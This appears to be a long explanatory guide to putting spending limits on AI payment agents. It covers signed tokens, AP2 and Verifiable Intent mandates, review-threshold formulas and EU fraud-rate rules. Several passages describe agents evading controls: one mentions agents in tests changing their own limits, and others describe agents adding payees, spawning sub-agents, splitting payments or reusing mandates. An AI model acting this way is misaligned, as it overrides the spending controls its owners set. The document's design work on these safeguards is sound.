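Systems usually tell an agent from a person by giving the agent its own identity. When a login service has checked who someone is, it issues an access token, a small piece of signed data that software attaches to each request in place of a password. An ordinary token names only the user. OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another without the user's password, has an extension called token exchange that adds an "actor" field. With this field, a token can record, for example, that an invoice agent is acting for a finance manager.

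The token also lists the service that should accept it, its purpose and its expiry time. The wholesaler's token might allow supplier payments but not changes to supplier records, and expire after ten minutes. The login service signs each token with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the token has changed. The agent therefore can't delete its own name and leave the manager's without making the token invalid.

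A thief could still copy the whole token, so the payment service can require the agent to sign every request with its own private key. Ordinary code should hold both the key and the token so that they never appear in text that the language model reads and might repeat to an attacker.

None of this helps if the agent can also log in with a person's credentials. If the manager's password is still saved in the agent's browser, for example, the agent can pay as the manager, and the bank will apply the manager's limit.

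### One request through the policy check

The agent asks to pay the packaging supplier's $640 invoice. The payment service checks the token's signature and expiry date, then reads the names of the finance manager and the agent. It looks up what the manager may do and what the mandate allows the agent to do, and applies whichever rule is stricter. If the company cuts the manager's own limit to $500, the agent can't pay more than $500 either, so people can't use the agent to exceed their own limits.

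Next, the service checks the payment against the mandate's payee list and limits. It passes, so the service adds $640 to the day's total, sends the money and records both names.

The service has to check the agent's daily total and update it in a single step. Suppose the agent has paid out $14,500 of its $15,000 daily limit, and two copies of it each request a $400 payment at the same moment. If the service checks both requests before it records either, it approves both, and the total reaches $15,300.

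With both names in the token, the service can treat the same payment differently depending on who is behind it:

| Request | Whose authority the service can verify | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| $640 from the agent | The agent's, under the manager's mandate | Pays |
| $4,700 from the agent | The same | Holds it as a draft |
| The $4,700 draft, after the clerk confirms it | The agent's and the clerk's | Pays |
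| $12,000 from the agent, after the clerk confirms it | The agent's and the clerk's | Refuses, because of the $10,000 hard limit |
| $12,000 from the manager directly | The manager's alone | Pays |

In the third row, the clerk has to confirm with their own login or passkey. Otherwise, the service couldn't distinguish this case from the one in the second row.

### AP2's mandates, open and closed

A token and a table of limits work well when the wholesaler's own bank or payment service does the checking, but an online shop that has never dealt with the wholesaler can't look up those limits. AP2, Google's open standard, solves this by putting the limits into signed mandates that the agent presents with each purchase.

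The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom, and from which card or account. It goes to the "credential provider", such as the wallet or bank that supplies the payment details, and to the other payment companies.

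Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions, such as "at most $200", while a closed one contains the final basket or amount. Both closed mandates include a hash of the checkout that the shop has signed, so an approval for one basket doesn't work for another.

The companies checking a purchase always receive closed mandates, and the key that signed them shows whether a person or an agent made the purchase. If a person was present, the signature represents that person's approval. If not, the agent's key signed the closed mandates, and the agent must also present the open mandates that the person approved earlier.

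A bank could use this to set two different limits, for example by accepting the agent's signature up to $200 and requiring the person's approval above that. AP2 lets a credential provider or a shop return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase, but it doesn't set the amount at which this should happen.

However, the person's signature may not come from their own key. AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, the user signs with the key tied to a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. In the second, the agent's provider collects the user's consent and then signs on their behalf. The second is simpler to set up, but a bank that accepts it is relying on the provider's claim that a person approved.

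### One pair of trainers, bought both ways

AP2's sample purchase is a pair of limited-edition gold trainers, women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant. The price is $199.

If the buyer is present, the agent fills the basket and asks the shop for a signed checkout. The trusted surface, a screen that runs without a language model, shows the buyer the shop, the trainers and the amount. The buyer approves with a fingerprint or similar check, and the surface signs both closed mandates. The agent passes the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token for this checkout. The shop receives the token with the checkout mandate, compares the mandate with its basket and starts the payment. The shop's payment processor then confirms that the token belongs to that basket. This purchase doesn't need a cap because the buyer has approved the exact amount,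 $199.

If the buyer is going to be away, the surface shows conditions for the buyer to approve instead. In the sample, AP2's open *Checkout Mandate* permits one pair of those trainers from Demo Merchant, and its open *Payment Mandate* permits a payment of up to $200 to the same shop. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key. Thirteen seconds after the buyer approves, the agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199, and six seconds later it signs a closed checkout mandate. The credential provider checks that $199 is within the cap and that Demo Merchant is on the list of payees before it issues the token. The shop checks the item, the quantity and its own name.

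The table shows who would stop a purchase that differed from these conditions.

| What goes wrong while the buyer is away | Who should stop it |
|---|---|
| The price is $209 | The credential provider |
| The agent chooses another shop | The credential provider and that shop |
| The agent chooses a different pair at $150 | The shop |
| Someone changes the basket after the agent has signed | The shop, because the hash no longer matches |
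| The agent buys a second pair for $199 | The agent's own software; payment companies may also refuse |

The third and fifth rows are weak points. The payment mandate doesn't list the items, so the credential provider can't tell that the trainers are the wrong ones. That check depends on the shop, which profits from the sale but will have poor evidence if it skips the check and the buyer complains.

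The second pair is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks of $200 as a total. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the first attempt. But AP2 relies on the agent's software to obey this rule, even though it otherwise treats agents as potential attackers. Credential providers and payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. A bank that wants to guarantee the $200 total should count the payments itself.

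Developers can also set the wrong limit by mistake. AP2 defines the cap on a payment in cents, so the sample's $200 cap appears as 20000. Yet the short example next to that definition gives a maximum of 100.50, and the example of a total budget is 1000.00. Both look like dollar amounts. Confusing cents with dollars would make a limit 100 times too high or too low. A company can easily check by attempting a test payment just above each limit.

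### Verifiable Intent, FIDO and Visa

Mastercard has a similar system called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to fit AP2 and work with other protocols, as its chief digital officer explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). AP2 lays out the whole sequence of a purchase, including who sends what to whom. Verifiable Intent defines the format of the signed records used as evidence and how to check them. It doesn't cover how messages travel between companies or how disputes are resolved.

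The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), builds the evidence in layers:

- The credential provider signs a record that links the user's card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
- The user's device signs either a final purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of conditions, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days.
- If the user set only conditions, the agent signs the final payment and the final checkout, each valid for about five minutes.

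A purchase the user confirmed has two layers, and one the agent completed has three. In the two-layer version, the user's record doesn't include a key for the agent, so the agent can forward the purchase but can't authorise a different one.

Software checks the amount, payee and merchant when the agent buys. The brand, colour and size are only informational, so an agent could buy the wrong size and still pass those checks unless the conditions name the exact product. A 30-day mandate also leaves far more time for errors or attacks than the one-hour mandate in AP2's sample.

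On April 28, 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. The alliance's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is reviewing both as the basis for common specifications. A second group, which launched with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate tasks and on clear boundaries between actions started by users and those started by agents. The alliance was still working on its framework in September, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, so details are likely to change for companies that build on either system now.

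Visa starts by verifying the cardholder's identity. Its *Intelligent Commerce* developer documentation requires companies to set up Visa's passkey service before their agents can send requests. Each passkey is tied to one card on one device. This links the agent to a cardholder who has proved their identity on a known device, but it doesn't limit what the agent buys. To limit purchases, Visa has promised spending limits and approved merchants in its ChatGPT connection.

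Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* that Visa also released a framework on April 18 for purchases that software makes according to preset criteria. Ten days earlier, Visa (2026) announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, which gives businesses a single connection for accepting agents that use different protocols and card networks. At the time, Visa was piloting it with selected partners, including Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

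Card payments still lack a consistent indicator that an agent made the purchase. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for card payments worldwide, says it may add one in future publications, along with a way to identify the particular agent. Until then, a bank may recognise agents from one system and miss those from another, so its lower limit for agents will apply to only some of them.

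### Putting the limit where the money moves

An agent may not follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. It also can't track what another copy of itself has just spent, whereas the payment service can count every payment under the mandate. AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code to check mandates, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else.

The bank can't do every check, though, because it has the amount, the account and the day's total but not the purchase order. The wholesaler's accounting system should therefore match invoices to orders. The bank or payment service should enforce the limits on amounts, payees and totals, so that they still apply if the agent bypasses the accounting system.

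Dakota's payment service handles USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. According to the company's documentation, the service checks each payment against the agent's mandate when the payment is due to go out. A payment that fitted the mandate when the agent scheduled it on Monday may no longer fit on Friday, and then it fails with an error. Fees count toward the limits, so if an agent pays 100 USDC and a developer's fee adds 10, the service counts 110 against both the cap per payment and the total for the period.

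Dakota also warns customers not to confuse a shared budget with separate budgets for each payee, a mistake that often leads them to authorise more than they intended. With three payees, a shared budget of 10,000 a month allows 10,000 in total, while a monthly cap of 10,000 for each payee allows 30,000. Under separate caps, adding a fourth payee would raise the total to 40,000 even if each cap stayed the same.

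### Who may change a limit

In tests, some agents have changed their own limits, so an agent must not have permission to change them or be able to obtain it.

At Dakota, only a recognised signer can change a mandate. Whoever adds a payee must make sure the mandate has an overall limit on the amount or number of payments, because otherwise each new payee would add a new budget. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding, since the new payee's budget starts unspent. Removing a payee is always allowed because it can only reduce what the agent may spend. The service keeps earlier versions of the mandate, so an auditor can see what the limit was on the day of a disputed payment.

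The wholesaler can follow the same pattern. The finance manager raises a limit with a passkey on a phone that the agent can't control, and a second person confirms the increase. Lowering a limit should take only one person, because it may be urgent.

The list of suppliers needs the same protection as the dollar amounts. If the bank copies its permitted accounts from the accounting system every night, an agent that can edit supplier records there can give itself a new payee by morning. An agent that can issue tokens or set up another agent with a fresh mandate can also get around its limits. If someone replaces a mandate at noon, the new one should carry over the day's total instead of starting from zero. Otherwise an agent that had spent $14,000 in the morning could spend another $15,000 in the afternoon.

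### What a valid signature cannot show

Signatures can prove that someone approved certain conditions and that a purchase met them, but not that the purchase was a good idea. If another shop sells the same trainers for $120, the $199 purchase still passes every check. According to AP2's documentation, planted text may lead an agent to a poor choice, and AP2 relies on the mandate to limit the loss.

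Some wishes are hard to turn into conditions that software can check. In October 2026 American Express published Intent Intelligence, a framework that records a customer's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, before an agent buys. It had no live users at the time. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the company also plans to protect customers from agents' errors, but its terms say claims may fail if the customer asked for something like the "best" or a "really nice" product. Every system described here has the same technical problem, because software can't check whether a purchase is "really nice".

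Other conditions are easy to write but missing from AP2's standard list. The ready-made conditions for a checkout cover only the merchant and the items, although the shop's signed checkout in AP2's sample also includes 30-day returns. An agent could therefore buy the right trainers from the right shop on terms that rule out a refund. AP2 lets developers define further conditions, so a company that cares about returns can add one if the shops it buys from can check it.

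A signature also doesn't show that the person read what they approved. People who click through a coding assistant's prompts will probably sign a mandate without reading it too, and the signature will then look like good evidence of a decision they didn't really make.

Many small purchases can be harder to control than one large one. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the first three orders cost $70, $90 and $80, a fourth for $75 brings the total to $315, which is over the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. To enforce the limit, someone has to know about the first three orders, which may have gone through different shops and payment companies.

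EMVCo's draft framework of September 2026 proposes "Intent Services", a shared record where shops, banks and payment companies could look up what the consumer allowed and whether the permission is still active. This would also help when consumers change their minds, since a signed mandate looks just as valid afterward. The proposal was open for comment until September 30, and nobody has to adopt it.

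Even a perfect shared record of payments can understate what the agent has agreed to. An agent that may spend $30 at a time could sign the wholesaler up for twelve software subscriptions at $25 a month, each with a one-year contract. The first month's payments would total $300, but the wholesaler would owe $3,600 over the year. To prevent this, the payment service could count each contract's full $300 cost on the day the agent signs it, or the agent could leave all contracts as drafts for a person to sign.

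## How is a threshold calculated from error rates, losses and the cost of review?

A payment system can enforce any limit, but the company has to choose the amount. The wholesaler should pay for a review when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs.

### The break-even amount

The calculation uses five quantities. Two of the letters, *c* and *d*, had other meanings in the earlier formula for drafting time.

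- *L* is the amount of the payment.
- *p* is the error rate, here the share of payments that are wrong, counted by number.
- *s* is the share of a wrong payment that the company never gets back.
- *d* is the reviewer's catch rate.
- *c* is the cost of one review.

If nobody reviews the payment, the company loses *p* × *s* × *L* on average. If a clerk reviews it, the company loses (1 − *d*) × *p* × *s* × *L* and also pays *c*. The review is therefore worth its cost when

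*d* × *p* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

and the approval threshold is the amount at which the two sides are equal:

*L* = *c* / (*d* × *p* × *s*).

Suppose a review costs $4, which is six minutes of a clerk's time at $40 an hour. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, also calculates the cost of review as time multiplied by hourly pay. If 1% of the agent's payments are wrong, the company recovers half the money and the clerk stops 80% of the errors, the threshold is

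$4 / (0.80 × 0.01 × 0.50) = $1,000.

This is the threshold in the wholesaler's mandate. Reviewing the $640 packaging invoice would prevent an average loss of $2.56, less than the $4 cost of the review. Reviewing the $4,700 invoice would prevent an average loss of $18.80.

Suppose 800 of the wholesaler's 1,000 monthly invoices are below $1,000 and average $300, while the other 200 average $4,000.

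| What the clerk reviews | Cost of review | Money lost for good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Everything | $4,000 | $1,040 | $5,040 |
| Payments above $1,000 | $800 | $2,000 | $2,800 |

Reviewing every invoice is barely cheaper than reviewing none, because the company spends $3,200 checking small invoices and prevents only $960 of losses on them.

The threshold changes in proportion to its inputs. It falls as the error rate rises, so it should be $500 if the true rate is 2% and $2,000 if the rate is 0.5%. Mistakes near the threshold cost little. Leaving a $1,500 payment unreviewed costs the wholesaler only $2 more, on average, than reviewing it, compared with $32 more for a $9,000 payment.

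Different kinds of payment also need different thresholds. For transfers between the company's own accounts, *s* might be only 2%, which gives a threshold of $25,000. For a new supplier, with an error rate of 5% and no chance of recovery, the threshold is $100.

### A poor reviewer raises the threshold

If the clerk stops only 13.6% of wrong payments, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the formula gives a threshold of about $5,900. The threshold is this high because the clerk catches so few errors, not because the agent can safely pay that much alone. An unreviewed $5,900 payment loses $29.50 on average, and this clerk's review would prevent only about $4 of that loss, which is no more than the review costs. If the clerk caught nothing, the formula would not justify reviewing a payment of any size.

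The high threshold is therefore a sign that the wholesaler needs a better check. On a $5,900 payment, a check that stopped 80% of errors would prevent an average loss of $23.60. The wholesaler could spend up to that amount on the check, enough for about 35 minutes of the clerk's time or a phone call to the supplier. Until it has such a check, it needs a hard limit that prevents the agent from handling large payments.

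### Paired limits with the same expected loss

A company that already has a limit for payments that a person confirms can use it to calculate a limit for payments the agent makes alone. It can set the agent's limit so that the average loss on a payment at either limit is the same.

Acting alone, the agent gets 1% of payments wrong. If the clerk stops 80% of those errors, 0.2% of payments are still wrong after review. The agent's limit should be 0.2% / 1%, or one fifth, of the interactive limit. If the clerk may confirm payments of up to $10,000, the agent may pay up to $2,000 alone. At either limit, the company loses an average of $10 per payment, assuming it recovers half the money from wrong payments.

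With the weak reviewer, 0.864% of payments are still wrong after review, so the two limits should be nearly equal. The company could raise the agent's limit to $8,640, but the average loss on a payment at either limit would then be about $43 instead of $10. If the company will accept an average loss of at most $10, it should lower the interactive limit to about $2,300 and leave the agent's at $2,000. The poor review is a reason to trust the clerk's approvals less, but it doesn't make the agent any more accurate.

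When the clerk types in the payment without a draft, the formula uses the clerk's own error rate. If that rate is also 1%, the clerk's limit is $2,000, the same as the agent's.

An agent makes payments faster than an employee, so it can lose more per day even when losses per payment are equal, and it still needs a cumulative limit.

### Limits from the loss that the company can bear

Average losses are a poor guide for setting the hard limit and the cumulative limit. On an ordinary day, the wholesaler's agent makes about 40 small payments totalling $12,000 and loses an average of $60 on them. But if a fraudster takes control of the agent or its software malfunctions, the agent could send out the full daily limit of $15,000, which is 250 times the average daily loss.

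The average recovery rate can also be misleading. A company that recovers half the money on average may get back every duplicate payment from suppliers and nothing from fraudsters. For these two limits, the company should assume it recovers nothing.

Suppose the finance manager decides that the wholesaler could lose $10,000 on one payment and still pay wages and suppliers on time. The hard limit is then $10,000. If the wholesaler could bear $15,000 from a single incident and someone reads the payment log every evening, the cumulative limit can be $15,000 a day. If someone reads the log only once a week, it has to be

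$15,000 / 7 = about $2,140 a day.

That is far below the $12,000 the agent pays on an ordinary day, so most invoices would have to wait for a person. Reading the log every evening might cost the wholesaler $10 a day, and it lets the agent do most of its work.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing the cheapest form of human oversight that meets a reliability target. A company can separately limit rare, severe losses, for example by capping Conditional Value at Risk, the average loss across the worst few cases. If an agent loses nothing in 99 months and $100,000 in the hundredth, its average monthly loss is $1,000, but its average over the worst 1% of months is $100,000. A small company may be able to afford to lose $1,000 every month but not $100,000 in a single month.

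The table combines the results for the invoice agent.

| Limit | How to calculate it | Clerk stops 80% of errors | Clerk stops 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | $4 / (catch rate × 1% × 50%) | $1,000 | $5,900 |
| Agent alone, average loss of $10 | $10 / (1% × 50%) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| After review, average loss of $10 | $10 / (share still wrong × 50%) | $10,000 | $2,300 |
| Hard limit | Bearable loss on one payment | $10,000 | $10,000 |
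| Cumulative limit | Bearable loss before someone reads the log | $15,000 a day | $15,000 a day |
| Agent may pay alone | The lowest limit that applies | Up to $1,000 | Up to $2,000 |
| Clerk may confirm | The lowest limit that applies | $1,000 to $10,000 | $2,000 to $2,300 |

With the good reviewer, the approval threshold sets how much the agent may pay alone. A $1,500 payment would stay within the accepted average loss, but reviewing it still saves more than it costs. With the weak reviewer, the clerk's confirmation is useful for almost no payments, and payments above $2,300 have no adequate check. The company would do better to keep the threshold at $1,000 and improve the review than to use the figures in the right-hand column.

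### Delay, wrong rejections and larger errors

A review costs more than the clerk's time. Payments go out later while drafts wait in the queue, and the clerk will sometimes reject a good one. Let *w* be the average cost of the delay, *f* the share of good payments that the clerk rejects, and *R* the cost of sorting out each rejection. Because nearly all payments are good, the threshold becomes approximately

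*L* = (*c* + *w* + *f* × *R*) / (*d* × *p* × *s*).

If the delay costs $1, and the clerk rejects one good payment in ten at a cost of $10 each, a review costs $6 in total and the threshold rises from $1,000 to $1,500.

Some delays cost more on larger payments. Suppose suppliers give a 2% discount for payment within ten days, and the queue makes the wholesaler miss it on one reviewed payment in ten. The delay then costs an average of 0.2% of the amount paid, while the review prevents losses of 0.4%. The net benefit is 0.2%, so a $4 review breaks even on a $2,000 payment. If the wholesaler misses the discount on one payment in five, the delay costs as much as the review saves, and no payment is large enough to justify a review. The clerk should then review drafts sooner instead of leaving them unreviewed.

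Errors may also become more likely as amounts rise, because large invoices have more lines and attract more fraud. An overall error rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for the wholesaler's small invoices and 3% for its large ones. The wrong payments would then make up 2.4% of the total value paid.

This doesn't change the $1,000 threshold much, because reviewing the small invoices would still cost more than it saves, but it lowers the amount that the clerk may safely confirm. After an 80% effective review, 0.6% of the large payments are still wrong, so the limit for an average loss of $10 falls from $10,000 to about $3,300. The wholesaler therefore has to measure error rates separately for small and large payments.

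### Splitting a payment to avoid review

A per-payment threshold fails if someone can divide the payment, as the fraudster did by splitting a false $4,800 bill into five of $960. The clerk stops such a bill 80% of the time when it is undivided, so it costs the wholesaler $960 on average if none of the money can be recovered. The five smaller bills never reach the clerk, so they cost the full $4,800.

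The defence is to apply the threshold to a running total. The payment system can add up everything it has paid a supplier since a person last reviewed one of that supplier's payments, and send the next invoice to the clerk if it would take the total above $1,000. The system still pays the first false bill, but the second would bring the total to $1,920, so it goes to the clerk, who can block it and the remaining bills.

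The rule also sends invoices from honest suppliers who bill often for review. The clerk would check every second $640 invoice from the packaging supplier. Small invoices total $240,000 a month, and each extra review requires more than $1,000 in small invoices, so there would be at most 240 extra reviews a month, costing $960. If the clerk spots the second false bill 80% of the time, the rule saves about $3,070 per attempted fraud of this size. It pays for itself if such an attempt happens at least about once every three months. A company that expects fewer attempts could apply the running total only to suppliers whose bills have risen suddenly.

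A daily limit can also fail because of when it resets. Suppose someone reads the log at six every evening, but the $15,000 daily limit resets at midnight. The agent could spend $15,000 between six and midnight and another $15,000 before the next reading, for a total of $30,000. The limit should cover the previous 24 hours or reset when someone reads the log, so that the exposure stays at $15,000. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' payments on blockchains, warns that a series of valid payments can exceed the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing.

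An agent can also split spending by delegating work to other agents. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for identifying agents, the budget in a token limits what the recipient is authorised to spend, but the token doesn't keep a running balance, so other software has to add up the payments. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, deducts a sub-agent's spending from both the sub-agent's budget and its parent's, so creating more sub-agents doesn't increase the total budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes cumulative ceilings that can only shrink as one agent delegates to the next, including a ceiling on irreversible effects.

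A running total can also be wrong if the bank's reply gets lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes reserving the money before the request goes out and counting it until there is reliable evidence of what happened. If the connection drops during a $400 payment, the wholesaler's system should leave the $400 in the day's total until the bank confirms that the payment failed.

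### Chow's rule: when to decline to decide

The break-even rule is older than AI agents. In 1970 Chow studied pattern recognition systems that could decline to classify an uncertain case. Under his model, the best strategy is to decline when the expected loss from deciding is greater than the cost of declining (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023, *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*). For the wholesaler's agent, declining means sending the payment to the clerk.

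Banks can apply the same rule to each transfer separately. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, treat a transfer as fraudulent if its estimated probability of fraud exceeds the cost of investigation divided by the amount. In their example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through loses €100 on average and investigating it costs €10, so the bank should investigate even though the transfer is probably legitimate. This is the wholesaler's formula with *d* and *s* both equal to 100%, which assumes that investigation catches every fraud and that the bank recovers nothing from the frauds it lets through.

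Some companies can't easily put a price on a review, for example because they have one clerk with a fixed number of hours. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives. The company can set the highest average loss it accepts on unreviewed cases and automate as many cases as that limit allows, or it can set the share of cases to automate and minimise the loss on them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a cut-off based on expected loss. A clerk with time for 200 drafts a month should therefore review the 200 with the highest expected loss. When every payment has the same error rate and recovery rate, these are the 200 largest.

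The amount of review needed depends partly on how well the system can identify the risky cases. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a combined accuracy of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A company that chose between the two by accuracy alone would pick the one that needed more review. These were medical audits, so the percentages don't apply to invoices.

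*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best results when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. This is another reason to set one threshold for known suppliers and another for new ones.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it on another. Nobody should loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors to make the results look acceptable. If no threshold meets the company's requirements, the system doesn't qualify to work alone.

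### Horvitz's rule: act, ask or wait

An agent can pay an invoice, ask first or leave it unpaid. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a rule for choosing among three such options. Its example is LookOut, an experimental Microsoft assistant that read emails as users opened them and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut created an appointment, asked the user or did nothing.

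LookOut did nothing, asked the user or created an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected value. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but if the user wants the appointment, creating it without asking is quicker. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the appointment is in a middle range, so the rule has two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

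The same method works for the $640 invoice. If it is wrong and the agent pays it, the wholesaler loses $320 after recoveries. Asking the clerk costs $4, and the clerk still misses one error in five. Leaving a genuine invoice unpaid costs, say, $30 in late fees and phone calls. The cheapest choice then depends on the chance that this particular invoice is wrong:

| Chance that the invoice is wrong | Cheapest choice |
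|---|---|
| Below about 1.6% | Pay it |
| From 1.6% to about 28% | Ask the clerk |
| Above 28% | Leave it unpaid and query it with the supplier |

Horvitz also points out that the cost of an interruption depends on what the user is doing. If the clerk is closing the month's accounts and a question costs $12 instead of $4, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is between about 5% and 19%. For invoices that aren't due yet, the agent could hold its questions until the clerk has finished.

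### Delegation envelopes

Recent proposals for agents combine the amount with other conditions. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions an organisation has authorised in advance a "delegation envelope". In their example, an agent rebooking an employee's trip after a meeting has moved may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. The agent has to ask at the edge of the envelope, and must escalate or do nothing outside it.

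An envelope also covers combinations of actions. Segregation of duties, for example, can forbid an employee from taking two steps together that are allowed separately. Armesto and Kolb therefore add rules for whole sequences, including limits on cumulative risk. Checking each $960 bill alone would miss the split payment, but a rule for the sequence could catch it.

In a second version of the envelope, the agent needs more confidence for more serious actions. Armesto and Kolb don't say how much more, and their paper is a conceptual proposal with no test results. The threshold formula can supply the numbers. If *p* is the chance that one particular payment is wrong, the agent may pay alone when its confidence is at least

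1 − *c* / (*d* × *s* × *L*).

With the wholesaler's figures, the chance of being right must be at least 98% for a $500 payment to go unreviewed, 99% for $1,000 and 99.8% for $5,000. If FSI-AgentGov's confidence score of 0.85 meant an 85% chance of being right, it would justify unreviewed payments of up to about $67, while the template allows $1,000.

The formula works only if the confidence figure is accurate, and language models often misjudge their own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The models were right in 75% to 80% of cases on average, but how often they escalated implied estimates of their own accuracy ranging from 76% to 97%.

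The models also differed in how much accuracy they required before acting. When the researchers told them how reliable a prediction was, some acted more often than they escalated once accuracy passed about 54%, while others escalated most cases even when it was over 90%. The models came from four families, and neither size nor family predicted which ones were cautious.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, so they should act only when accuracy was above 75%. When the models also used extra reasoning, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 62.0% to 78.8%. Further training raised the Qwen model's share to almost 100%, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made up its own estimates and its score fell to about 84%. For payments, it is simpler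 to estimate accuracy from past results and let ordinary software apply the formula.

Shaikh (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, which covers agents that can hand a task to a stronger model. Improving the agent's confidence estimates helps more than improving the decision rule, and the worst failures occur when the agent is confidently wrong. Shaikh's formula also allows for mistakes by the stronger model, which redoes the task instead of checking a draft. If the first agent is right 99% of the time and the second only 98%, handing the task over makes the result worse, whatever the amount. The same would apply at the wholesaler if a clerk ignored the agent's draft and entered the payment from scratch.

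*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a person reviews every payment because payments are irreversible. The threshold formula doesn't justify this. If the wholesaler could never recover a wrong payment, *s* would be 100% and the threshold would fall only to $500. Reviewing a $300 invoice would cost $4 and prevent an average loss of $2.40. The strict rule makes more sense for a new agent whose error rate is still unknown.

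Published designs rarely explain how they arrive at their threshold amounts. In a worked example, *Provable Authority* (2026) gives an invoice agent limits of $5,000 and $25,000 and requires a second approver above $25,000. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes thresholds for banks based on amount, risk and reversibility, but leaves their values to future work.

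A company can test a threshold it has already chosen by calculating the error rate that would justify it. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly makes implicit assumptions about costs and benefits. If a review costs $4 and stops 80% of errors, and half of any wrong payment can be recovered, a $5,000 approval threshold makes sense only if the agent gets no more than one payment in 500 wrong. A $10,000 threshold requires an error rate of no more than one in 1,000.

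## How are error rates measured, and when should a limit rise or fall?

The wholesaler's $1,000 threshold is based on an estimate that its agent gets 1% of payments wrong, so the company has to measure that rate and adjust the threshold when the rate changes. Payment providers in the EU already follow a similar rule, but it is based on fraud rather than mistakes.

### Europe's fraud-rate table

A customer who pays online in the EU normally has to pass strong customer authentication, which means proving their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. A bank or other payment provider may skip this check for payments that it judges to be low-risk. The largest payment it may exempt depends on its own fraud rate. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets three bands for this exemption, known as transaction risk analysis:

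| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The wholesaler pays its suppliers by credit transfer, which moves money directly from one bank account to another. To exempt a €100 transfer, a provider needs a fraud rate almost nine times lower than it needs to exempt a €100 card payment.

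The provider calculates the fraud rate by dividing the total value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments of one type over 90 days by the value of all remote payments of that type. Fraud counts in full even if the provider gets the money back. For example, €13,000 of fraud on €10 million of card payments gives a rate of 0.13%.

Some providers wanted to calculate a separate fraud rate for each band of payment amounts. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the detailed rules, rejected this in an official answer, *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*. A provider with a fraud rate of 0.10% across all its remote card payments may exempt only those up to €100, however little fraud it has among payments of €200.

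The overall rate also mixes payments that passed authentication with payments that skipped it, which can hide a high fraud rate among the exempt payments. Suppose €1 million of the €10 million skipped authentication and contained €10,000 of fraud, while the other €9 million contained €1,800. The overall rate is 0.118%, so the provider keeps its €100 exemption, even though 1% of the exempt money went to fraudsters. Providers have to record the two groups separately, so a regulator can ask for the split. The wholesaler should likewise record its agent's unreviewed payments separately from those that a clerk confirmed.

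Even with a low fraud rate, the provider must analyse each small payment as it happens. It can't exempt a payment if it finds, for example, unusual spending, malware or a known fraud pattern.

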